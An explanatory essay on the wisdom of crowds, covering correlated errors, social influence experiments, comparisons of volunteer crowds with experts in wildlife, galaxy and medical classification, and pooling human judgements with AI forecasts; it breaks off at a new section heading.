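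Recruiting a more varied crowd helps only if different sorts of people make different mistakes. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* found that every demographic group assessed underestimated how many Americans support climate policies by at least 20 per cent. Very liberal respondents underestimated support by 22 per cent and very conservative respondents by 33 per cent. The figure was 28 per cent for people without a high-school diploma and 27 per cent for people with doctorates. A perfectly representative sample of Americans would therefore still have been wrong by a wide margin.

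### Asking the same person twice

One person can act as a small crowd by guessing twice and averaging the guesses. Researchers call this the inner crowd, or the crowd within. It shows how much of a person's error varies randomly from one guess to the next and how much stays the same.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a test in which nearly 7,000 readers guessed the distance from Paris to Moscow (2,486 km) twice. The typical error of a first guess was 918 km. Averaging the first guesses of two random readers reduced it to 714 km. Averaging one reader's two guesses reduced it only to 916 km with the arithmetic mean, and raised it to 940 km with the geometric mean. With the wildest answers removed, adding a second guess from the same person reduced the error by about 13 km, while adding a second person's guess reduced it by about 200 km.

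Oddly, the average of all the readers' guesses in the Astral Codex Ten post was off by at least 243 km, more than the average from a typical crowd of 100. The post attributes this to chance, since there was only one crowd of that size. I find this hard to believe, because the random error in an average of almost 7,000 independent guesses should be a few tens of kilometres at most. Most of the miss was probably bias. One possible source, which the post mentions, is a common map projection that might mislead everybody in the same way.

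A much larger test used a Dutch casino's yearly contest to guess the number of objects in a glass container. Several hundred thousand people entered, some more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem published the results, and Astral Codex Ten interprets them to mean that an infinite number of guesses by one person would be about as accurate as one guess each by two people.

If an endless series of guesses from one person is worth one guess each from two people, and different people's errors are independent, then the formula for effective crowd size gives $1/\rho = 2$, so the errors in one person's guesses correlate at about 0.5. Roughly half of the person's squared error remains however often they guess. Their first two guesses are together worth $2/1.5$, or about 1.3 people. Waiting longer between guesses helped because the guesses became less correlated.

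Fiechter and Kornell also found a benefit from averaging one person's guesses in their asterisk-counting experiment, without a long delay between guesses. But in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons conclude that averaging doesn't always help, and that it depends on how people come up with the second guess. This may be why the results vary so much, since someone who changes the first number only slightly gains almost nothing from averaging.

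Averaging also helps less when one expert repeats the same mistake across several assessments. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared averaging assessments from several experts with averaging one expert's assessments made by different methods. Both improved accuracy, but adding experts generally helped much more. A new method can correct a slip, but an expert's misconceptions will probably affect every method they try.

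### When everyone consults the same AI

People who consult the same source before answering can all repeat its errors, and large language models are now an obvious example of such a source. A model can introduce these shared errors even if it makes every individual more accurate.

Suppose 100 people make unbiased, independent errors of typical size 30, so their average misses by about 3. An AI model makes errors of typical size 20 on the same questions, unrelated to theirs. If everyone moves 30 per cent of the way towards the model's answer, each person's typical error falls from 30 to about 22. But the error of the crowd's average rises from about 3 to about 6.4, because every answer now contains 30 per cent of the model's error. The effective crowd size falls from 100 to about 12.

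Using different models would help if they made different errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled questions from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Newer models have since replaced all three.

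This correlation alone doesn't show that the models share misconceptions. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who ignored the questions and independently picked probabilities scattered around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.86, despite sharing no misconceptions. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if that research measured error in the same way. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

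Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that models' errors differ enough that combining their forecasts can improve accuracy. He collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions and used the older questions to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 newer questions, whose answers could not have been in the models' training data, the weighted combination beat every single model and the simple averages. The models were still less accurate than the prediction market the questions came from.

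Spiro examined whether AI errors have spread to human crowds, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the human forecasts from just before the release with those from February 2023 or soon after. The crowd's forecasts had moved somewhat towards the AI forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people were also learning more about what was going to happen, which would move them towards any roughly accurate forecast. After controlling for movement towards the true outcome, Spiro found that the crowd had moved only about 2 per cent of the way towards the AI forecasts, which is statistically indistinguishable from no movement.

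The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule out weak transmission. It is better evidence against strong transmission, because even the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval is only about 7 per cent of the way. The human forecasts were also no less varied than before.

Spiro suggests that the influence ran mostly from humans to models, which learned human biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, human forecasts were already most biased on largely the same subjects as the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. This evidence is only suggestive, because the correlation is based on just five subjects and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions.

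These results are weak evidence of how people use AI now. Metaculus forecasters are experienced and have reasons to think for themselves, and the test covered only the first few months after ChatGPT's release. The AI forecasts also came from models that Spiro queried in 2025, not from the version of ChatGPT that people could have consulted at the time. Spiro proposes a randomised experiment in which only some forecasters get help from AI, which would be a much more direct test.

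## Does seeing other people's answers help or harm?

People can pick up errors from one another as well as from a common source, but experiments seem to disagree about whether seeing other people's answers makes a crowd less accurate. In some, it made the answers more alike but the crowd no more accurate, while in others it made the crowd clearly more accurate. Much of the conflict disappears when we separate the accuracy of the crowd's average from the accuracy of its members, and seeing someone's number from hearing their reasons.

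### Seeing only the numbers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders were on record for 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the average of their group's latest answers, everyone's previous answers, or, in the control condition, nothing.

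Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread, but the crowd's error barely changed. The researchers measured this error with the geometric mean because the guesses were so skewed. On the question about murders, the correct answer was 198, and the first guesses had a geometric mean of 174 and an arithmetic mean of 838. As the answers bunched together, the truth often ended up near the edge of their range or outside it. The students also became more confident. Someone who asked such a group for advice would see 12 confident people in close agreement and could easily take that as a sign that they were right.

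But the individual students probably became more accurate. By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of answers falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average error of its members has to fall. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed that it did.

Suppose 16 people make unbiased, independent errors of typical size 40, so their average misses by about 10. They see the average, and each moves halfway towards it. The average stays the same, but each person's typical error falls from 40 to about 22. Their errors now correlate at about 0.16, but the average is no less accurate, because the smaller individual errors exactly make up for the correlation. However, an observer who doesn't know that people adjusted their answers would think the average twice as precise as it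 is, because the spread of answers has halved, which halves the usual standard error of the average from 10 to 5.

Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, analysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers, where a trial is one group answering one question. People's answers became more alike in 90 per cent of the trials. Those who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse. In most conditions, this was true even when their group's average got worse. The exception was groups in which one person had far more influence than the rest. When the average of such a group got worse, members who changed their answers were no more likely to improve than to get worse.

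### Who gets copied?

Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested the effect of unequal influence in an experiment first published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar, the calories in a plate of food or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. They put 1,040 of them in networks of 40. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half one central person had many more than the others. People in the networks answered once alone, then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. The other 320 answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

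In the evenly connected networks, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43 per cent and the average individual error by 23 per cent. The error of the crowd's mean answer also fell by 10 per cent, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first guesses, and the error of its median fell by 12 per cent.

Becker attributes the improvement in the mean to accurate people being more stubborn. The worse someone's first guess was, the more they tended to change it, with a correlation of 0.41. That correlation alone is weak evidence, since people with extreme guesses have further to move. But if everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours, the mean would not have changed. Madirolas and de Polavieja had already found in the Zurich data that people closer to the truth revised less (*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, 2015).

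If a jar holds 100 beans and three people guess 100, 160 and 190, their mean is 150. If they all move halfway to the mean, it stays at 150. If the first person moves only a tenth of the way while the others still move halfway, the guesses become 105, 155 and 170, and the mean falls to about 143. If the others instead move halfway towards one person's guess, the mean falls to 125 when that guess is 100 and rises to 170 when it is 190.

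In the centralised networks, the crowd improved if the central person's first guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and got worse if it was on the other side. Overall, these crowds were as likely to get worse as to get better.

The Zurich experiment found no clear improvement in its crowds, even though nobody in them was central. Becker calculates that the experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement. The crowds' error did fall slightly, especially among students who saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the skew in the guesses. Most guesses were too low and the arithmetic mean shown to the students was usually too high, so moving towards the mean happened to help. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their titles and abstracts suggest.

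*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the best spread of influence depends on the first guesses. Crowds did better with evenly spread influence when those guesses roughly followed a bell curve, and with more centralised influence when they had a long tail. A few extreme guesses can badly distort the mean of a skewed crowd, and a central person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of them. Taking the median would avoid much of this problem without giving anybody extra influence. The same reasoning may explain why open discussion sometimes beats exchanging numbers and sometimes does worse, a question that *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) examines.

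In all of these experiments, people gave a first answer before they saw anyone else's. Copying can do much more damage when people answer in turn, because the first few can determine what everyone else says. This is a form of herding, or following other people's answers instead of one's own information.

Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question one after another. Each person hears all the earlier answers and has a private clue that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own clue. When the first two people agree, the third should go along with them even if their own clue disagrees, and so should everyone after that. When the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people start afresh. Two people are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so the crowd settles on the wrong answer $0.16/0.52$,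 or about 31 per cent, of the time.

If 101 people each had a 60 per cent chance of being right and answered independently, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. When people answer in turn and hear earlier answers, most of them are right 69 per cent of the time, so listening helps them individually. But it also destroys most of the information that an organiser could have collected from independent answers. This is a theoretical result, and Becker could find no experiment on how simply exchanging yes-or-no answers affects a group's accuracy.

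Nobody in this example feels pressure to agree, but people in real meetings often do. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they were anonymous than when they could see each other.

### Exchanging reasons

If people share only their numerical answers, and everyone revises by moving towards the others' answers, no revised answer can be higher than the highest first guess or lower than the lowest. If all the first guesses were too low, the revised ones will be too low as well, however long the group goes on exchanging numbers. By exchanging reasons, however, a group can reach an answer that none of its members started near.

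Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. Groups of five then had a minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. The main comparison uses the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete answers.

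The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than that of the average of all 1,400 first answers. Answering a second time doesn't explain this, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3 per cent on the four questions that nobody discussed.

It may seem strange that 20 people could beat 1,400, but it is what one would expect if discussion reduces bias. Suppose individual answers have a bias of 10 and a random error of 40. The average of 1,400 of them has an expected squared error of about 101, nearly all of it from bias. If discussion halves the bias to 5, and a group's agreed answer has a random error of 16, the average of four groups has an expected squared error of $25 + 256/4 = 89$. (These numbers are invented, but Navajas and colleagues did find that the agreed answers were less biased than the average of the same people's first answers, with p = 0.03.)

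Discussion made answers more alike within each group but less alike between groups, so it helped to average answers from many groups. Taking each final answer from a different group reduced the average's error by 26 per cent compared with taking the same number of answers from fewer groups. Someone who can question 20 people after such discussions should therefore pick them from 20 different groups.

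The groups apparently did more than discard silly guesses. Their agreed answers beat seven simple rules for combining the members' first guesses, including taking the mean, taking the median and going with the most confident person. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, participants rated how well different descriptions matched the way they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10, well above the rating for averaging. People don't always know how they reached a decision, so these ratings are weak evidence of what happened in the groups.

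A bigger gap in the evidence, as Becker points out, is that Navajas and colleagues compared discussion to no contact at all, but not to exchanging only numbers. Gustafson and colleagues made that comparison in 1973 and found that discussion improved estimates while written feedback didn't, but their groups were very small.

*Groups Really Do Make Better Decisions* (Starr, 2026) describes three more recent experiments by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications*, with 900 people in total. In the first, groups of four discussed numerical questions in chatrooms without instructions. Groups that broke a question into smaller parts were more accurate than groups that mostly exchanged their first guesses. Better-informed groups may have been more likely to think of doing this, so in the second experiment the researchers told some groups to share their estimates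 and average them, and others to split the question into parts. The groups that split the question were consistently more accurate.

In the third experiment, everyone split the question into parts. Half worked alone and half in groups, and the groups were more accurate. Starr attributes this to people checking each other's estimates. But the average of four people's answers would normally be more accurate than one person's answer even without discussion, so the comparison shows a benefit from discussion only if the researchers also averaged the answers of people working alone. Starr reports the direction of these results but not their size, so it is hard to judge whether the method is worth the extra time.

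Splitting a question into parts is often called Fermi estimation. To estimate the number of steps in a monument, a group might guess the number of floors and the number of steps per floor, then multiply. This doesn't necessarily remove bias. Suppose the monument has 12 floors with 20 steps each, or 240 steps. If people underestimated each part the way crowds underestimate large numbers, with a slope of 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, they would guess about 9.4 floors and 14.8 steps per floor. Multiplying these gives 139, the same as a direct guess with that slope. The method helps if people know more about the parts than about the whole, as they might with a flight of stairs.

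Discussion could also increase bias if someone makes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where a group's answer is easy to check and nobody has a reason to mislead the others.

People can also benefit from hearing reasons without having to agree on an answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after they read a debate between two AI models. Single judges were right 41 per cent of the time before the debate and 58 per cent after it. The experiment recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong beliefs about each topic, so the 41 per cent is not a good estimate of the public's accuracy. The researchers also tried several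 ways of combining human judges, including discussion. A weighted vote was the most accurate, rising from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it.

### Should an expert look at the crowd's answer?

None of the four main experiments on estimation seems to have compared the crowd with an outside expert. The "expert rule" that Navajas and colleagues tested was to follow the most confident of the five group members. These experiments are therefore evidence about how to improve a lay crowd, and we would need a separate comparison to know whether the improved crowd could beat a specialist.

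Pilgrim and Becker checked whether contact with a group hurts its most skilled members, whom they identified by their accuracy on other questions. These people were also more likely to improve than to get worse. But they were ordinary participants who were good at the task, so a specialist might have less to gain.

In theory, an expert can gain from a much less accurate crowd by giving it little enough weight. If the expert's error has variance $\sigma_i^2$, the crowd's average has variance $\sigma_g^2$, and the errors are unbiased and independent, the best weight for the expert's own answer is

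$$w = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_g^2}.$$

An expert with a typical error of 10 who sees a crowd average with a typical error of 20 should weight their own answer at 80 per cent and the crowd's at 20 per cent. That reduces the expert's typical error to about 8.9. Weighting the two equally would raise it to 11.2, and the expert gains nothing by giving the crowd 40 per cent or more.

Pilgrim and Becker conclude that even experts should always give the group some weight, but that conclusion depends on the errors being independent. If the expert and the crowd had learned from the same sources and their errors correlated at 0.5, the best weight for the crowd's answer in this example would be zero.

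## How do crowds compare with experts at estimating and classifying?

Even the broadest test of crowd estimation, *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, included no outside experts, so it can show how crowds compare with their own members but not with specialists. Camelia Simoiu, Sharad Goel and colleagues recruited 1,707 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked questions in 50 domains, from the populations of countries to dog breeds and the prices of products on Amazon. For each domain, student volunteers found an existing collection of questions online and picked 20 at random. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice ones.

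The crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile of its members on numerical questions and the 60th on multiple-choice ones. The second figure understates the crowd's performance because of how the ranking treats ties. If 80 per cent of people get a question right and the crowd does too, the crowd ranks at the 60th percentile, even though nobody did better. The crowd picked the right option on 72 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

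The crowd ranked higher over a whole domain than on a typical question, but how much higher depended on whether the same people kept doing well. Hardly anyone was consistently good at estimating prices, so the crowd rose from the 62nd percentile on a typical question to the 94th over the domain. For country populations, it rose only from the 62nd to the 75th, because some people reliably knew more than others. Simoiu and colleagues call these people "experts", although they were ordinary participants who did well. If some amateurs can consistently beat the crowd in a domain, a trained specialist probably can too.

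Some participants saw other people's answers before giving their own. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident people, made no clear difference to the crowd's rank. But showing the current consensus reduced the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72 to 67 per cent. The first three people to answer saw no one else's answers, and when they happened to do badly, the crowd that could see the consensus didn't recover.

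The harm is less clear for numerical questions. The crowd's rank fell from 66 when people saw nothing to 63 when they saw the consensus, but its average relative error also fell, from 22 per cent to 19 per cent. A few very bad estimates can greatly raise the average error while barely changing the average rank, which may be why the rank worsened but the error improved.

### Labelling animals and galaxies

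Image classification allows better comparisons with experts because researchers can show both groups the same pictures. Snapshot Serengeti is a website where volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) describes how more than 28,000 volunteers chose from 48 species and groups of species. The site did not train or test them first. About 27 people classified a typical photograph with an animal in it, and the species with the most votes became the crowd's answer.

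On 3,829 randomly chosen images, the crowd's answer matched the final answer of a panel of wildlife experts 97.9 per cent of the time. Individual experts matched the panel's answer 96.6 per cent of the time and individual volunteers about 85 per cent. This is one of the clearest cases of laypeople doing as well as outside experts in the experts' own field. But five volunteers together reached only about 90 per cent and ten about 95 per cent, so it took more than ten to match one expert.

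It is probably safer to say that the crowd matched the experts than that it beat them. In an earlier paper, *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (2015), the crowd scored 96.6 per cent on a slightly larger set that included images with more than one species.

The volunteers also tended to misclassify the same photographs, such as those showing a blurred animal or only part of one. If five people were each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97 per cent of the time, but the volunteers' majority was right 90 per cent of the time. Because volunteers shared these errors, accuracy levelled off at about 98 per cent however many people looked.

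The overall figure mostly reflects common animals, since about 42 per cent of the images in the 2015 test contained wildebeest, which the crowd identified correctly 99 per cent of the time. The crowd did worse on Grant's gazelles (82 per cent), which volunteers confused with the much more common Thomson's gazelles. In the 2016 paper, when the crowd answered "jackal" it was right only 70 per cent of the time, and when it answered "aardwolf" only 50 per cent. For very rare animals such as civets and striped hyenas, accuracy remained low even with 30 volunteers.

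Base rates explain part of this. The crowd labelled 5,303 images as spotted hyenas and 115 as striped hyenas. If 53 of the images labelled as striped hyenas actually showed spotted ones, nearly half of the striped hyena labels would be wrong, even though the errors would equal only about 1 per cent of the number labelled as spotted hyenas. Swanson and colleagues also suggest that volunteers get less practice with rare species and are especially eager to report them.

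Disagreement among volunteers was a good warning of error. The researchers measured it on a scale from 0, where everyone chose the same species, to 1, where the votes were evenly split. The crowd was right on 99.8 per cent of images that scored below 0.5 and on 85 per cent of those above it. A project can therefore send experts the images on which volunteers disagree. Someone studying a rare species would also need to check uncertain images that the crowd labelled as similar-looking common species, because some may show the rare one.

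Volunteers may not do as well elsewhere as they did in the Serengeti. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (Egna, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) compared the Serengeti project with two others that used the same website and voting rule. Volunteers were right on 93.5 per cent of the images from a project in the Peruvian Amazon, but only 83.4 per cent of those from Wildwatch Kenya. The lower Kenyan score is more likely to be due to the camera settings than to the number of volunteers, since each Kenyan image went to about ten people and ten had been enough for 95 per cent accuracy in the Serengeti. The Kenyan cameras took one photograph at a time, whereas the others usually took three in a row, which makes a moving animal easier to spot. Single photographs are probably harder for experts too, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean a wider gap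 between volunteers and experts.

Astronomers had already used the same method to sort galaxies by shape. *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) compared volunteers' labels with three catalogues by professional astronomers and found agreement above 90 per cent in most cases. However, the comparisons included only galaxies on which at least 80 per cent of the volunteers' votes agreed, with somewhat more weight given to volunteers who usually agreed with others. Of 2,275 galaxies in one professional catalogue, only 1,300 met this threshold. The other 43 per cent were presumably harder to classify, so leaving them out raised the measured agreement.

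Volunteers did less well on finer details. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) asked them whether a galaxy had a bar, which is a straight band of stars across its centre. At least half of the volunteers saw one in 94 per cent of the galaxies that a professional catalogue listed as strongly barred, but in only 32 per cent of the weakly barred ones. The website's example picture showed a bar that stretched across the whole galaxy, which may have biased the whole crowd by leading volunteers not to look for shorter ones.

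Rings and mergers were harder still. The same catalogue listed no ring in more than a third of cases where most of the votes for an odd feature were for a ring. Agreement improved to about 75 per cent when more than five people had voted for one. Votes for a merger (two galaxies colliding) had a correlation of only 0.14 with another expert catalogue's measure of how distorted a galaxy looked, but this is a rather unfair test because galaxies can be distorted for other reasons.

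### How many paid non-experts equal one expert?

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tried to measure how crowds compare with experts on language tasks. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative each headline was overall. Ten workers rated each headline on each scale, and six experts had already rated the same headlines. The researchers scored each expert by correlating that expert's ratings with the average of the other five experts' ratings. They scored averages of workers' ratings against groups of five experts in the same way.

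Averaged over all seven ratings, a single expert scored 0.60 and the average of four workers scored 0.61. This is the source of the claim that four non-experts are worth one expert. But the number of workers needed to match an expert varied a lot between emotions, from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell short, scoring 0.69 compared with the expert's 0.71. All 7,000 ratings cost $2, so the workers were good value even when it took nine to match one expert.

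The workers also did well at rating how similar 30 pairs of words were. The average of ten workers' ratings correlated at 0.952 with earlier published ratings, compared with 0.958 for ten people in a previous study. The workers did slightly less well at judging whether one sentence followed from another. The majority answer from ten workers matched the official answer 89.7 per cent of the time, while experts had agreed with each other 91 to 96 per cent of the time on parts of the same collection.

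"Four workers equal one expert" means here only that four workers predict experts' opinions about as well as another expert does. Those opinions are the standard because no instrument can measure the fear in a headline.

### When experts' labels are the ground truth

Experts' opinions are also the standard for accuracy in much of the research on classification. If one expert's label counts as the correct answer, that expert scores 100 per cent by definition, and a crowd can at best tie.

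Scoring a crowd by how often it agrees with an expert can rank a less accurate crowd above a more accurate one. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions about images and is right 95 per cent of the time, while a crowd is right 97 per cent of the time and makes errors independently of the expert. They agree when both are right ($0.95 \times 0.97$) or both are wrong ($0.05 \times 0.03$), so the crowd scores about 92 per cent. A second crowd that repeats all the expert's mistakes and gets another 2 per cent of the images wrong scores 98 per cent, although it is right only 93 per cent of the time.

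One way to check whether the crowd or the experts are right is to re-examine the cases where they disagree. When *Galaxy Zoo* volunteers disagreed with a professional catalogue about which way ten spiral galaxies turned, the researchers checked and found that the catalogue was wrong about all ten. Snow and colleagues asked workers which meaning of "president" applied in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the official label only once, by nine votes to one, on a sentence about the Egyptian president, which the official label had wrongly marked as referring to the head of a company.

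Rechecking only the answers on which the crowd and an expert disagree is fairer to the crowd, but it misses the mistakes they share. In the Serengeti project, one expert usually looked at each test image. Swanson and colleagues explain that two of the researchers made the final decision if the expert disagreed with the crowd or found the image especially difficult. This review made it possible for the crowd to outscore individual experts. But if an expert confidently made the same mistake as the crowd, nobody rechecked the image and both were marked correct. Both scores are therefore probably a little too high.

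Sometimes the experts can't agree on an answer. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo* (2015), volunteers matched patches of radio emission to the galaxies that produced them. Ten of the project's scientists classified 100 images, many of which they had picked for being difficult. Three or more scientists dissented on 16 of the images, and after further discussion the group decided that 10 could not be settled without new observations. They concluded that 90 per cent was the highest accuracy to expect from volunteers or experts.

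The volunteers' most popular answer matched the scientists' on 74 of the 100 images. By the counts in the paper's table, it matched on 47 of the 53 images where at least nine of the ten scientists agreed, but on only 6 of the 16 where three or more dissented. (The percentages in the paper's text are lower and imply about 65 matches in total.) The scientists were badly split on 10 of the 26 mismatches, so not all 26 should be counted as volunteer errors.

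Researchers can occasionally find a crowd's bias without expert labels. The *Galaxy Zoo* researchers showed volunteers mirror images of some galaxies. Mirroring turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so an unbiased crowd should swap its answers. The volunteers were biased towards answering "anticlockwise". Few questions have such a symmetry, though, and a better solution is a ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the image.

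### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

Medicine can sometimes provide that kind of ground truth, for instance when a laboratory examines tissue from a suspicious mole. But the crowds in most studies of pooled diagnosis are made up of doctors, so while these studies are good evidence that professionals should combine their opinions, they are very weak evidence about what laypeople can do.

In breast screening, a radiologist reads an X-ray and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. Calling back more patients finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy people. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent decisions by majority vote and by two kinds of quorum rule, under which a patient is called back if enough radiologists favour it. All three rules caught more cancers than single radiologists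 did, with fewer false alarms. The pooled decisions also outperformed the best individual radiologist.

*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooling several readers' decisions about X-rays of the lower spine gave better results than the average reader in the group. The group beat its best reader only when its members were about equally skilled. If one reader was much better than the others, the group did worse than that reader alone. So a hospital that knows who its best reader is may do better to rely on that person, or at least give their opinion more weight.

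In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, the study in which eight non-experts matched one expert, groups of three to eight non-experts correctly detected some conditions more often than the average expert did. Answers that took someone longer than usual didn't help, and they made small groups less accurate. The study treats slow answers as a sign of low confidence and suggests leaving them out. It proposes using the method with groups of physicians, whatever their expertise, rather than with the general public.

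Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, tested a more open-ended kind of diagnosis using 1,572 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and medical students practise on written cases. Of the 2,069 people who took part, about 59 per cent were doctors still in training, 21 per cent fully qualified doctors and 20 per cent students. Each person ranked possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted the list as correct if the right diagnosis was in the top three.

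To combine lists, the researchers gave a first choice 1 point, a second choice ½ and a third choice ⅓. Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure, and another lists pulmonary embolism, pericarditis and pneumonia. Pulmonary embolism gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1.33, pericarditis 0.5 and heart failure 0.33. The pair's answer is the three diagnoses with the most points. Unlike a majority vote, this method lets even two people improve on one.

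Individuals were right 62.5 per cent of the time, pairs about 75 per cent and groups of nine 85.6 per cent. Groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 percentage points when the researchers used only each person's first choice and the group's top answer, which suggests that groups did not gain mainly by filling the three places with more ideas.

The researchers also compared a specialist in the relevant field, such as a cardiologist on a heart case, with groups of people from other fields on 166 cases. The specialists were right 66.3 per cent of the time, pairs of non-specialists 77.7 per cent and groups of nine 85.5 per cent.

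Like the nutritionists who estimated calories, the specialists had little advantage on this task. Non-specialists working alone were right 63.9 per cent of the time, so the specialists were barely better, and the difference could easily be chance. Part of a specialist's skill may also be knowing what to ask and which tests to order, but the written cases already included the important symptoms and test results, so the specialists had no chance to use that skill. The study therefore doesn't show that two random doctors are better than a cardiologist at treating heart disease.

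The correct answer was the diagnosis each case's author had in mind, and someone had to judge whether a differently worded answer meant the same thing. Two of the researchers practised this on trial cases and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then scored all the answers. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* criticises this step as slow and open to disagreement. The scoring probably affects the exact percentages more than the comparison between individuals and groups, because the same person scored both.

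Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, also found that pooling general practitioners' opinions in simulated groups made diagnoses more accurate. The evidence for combining doctors' independent opinions is therefore fairly consistent across several kinds of medicine, although simulations leave out the practical problem of finding time for a second doctor.

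### Adding an AI to the group

An AI system can take one of the places in such a group. Berger and colleagues tested a simple way to do this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, that is the final answer. If they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_M$, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

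$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + p_H(1-p_H)p_M.$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the correct side.

Suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time, so that a majority vote of three is right about 78 per cent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the tree reaches about 83 per cent, better than either the human vote or the AI alone. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the tree reaches only 87 per cent. In this example, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 84 per cent.

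Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets. Two contained skin images judged by about 150 dermatologists each, with tissue examination as the ground truth. The others had mostly lay participants and covered deepfake videos, predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and two sets of political forecasts. In all six, the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes of 15 people.

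The tree did well partly because the AI was usually more accurate than the people and partly because the AI made different mistakes. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely related to other people's answers than to the AI's. Adding the AI therefore canceled more errors than adding another person would have.

In all six datasets, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree, even on the skin images, where the human judges were specialists. The comparison used fairly old AI systems, such as a deepfake detector from 2021 and a language model from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. If people's accuracy has stayed about the same, the gap between the tree and a current AI system is probably wider.

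Legal accountability and public trust may still be reasons to involve a person, as Berger and colleagues mention. Under their method, at least one person always agrees with the final decision, but this requirement made decisions somewhat less accurate on these six tasks.

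## Can ordinary people check and write up facts as well as professionals?

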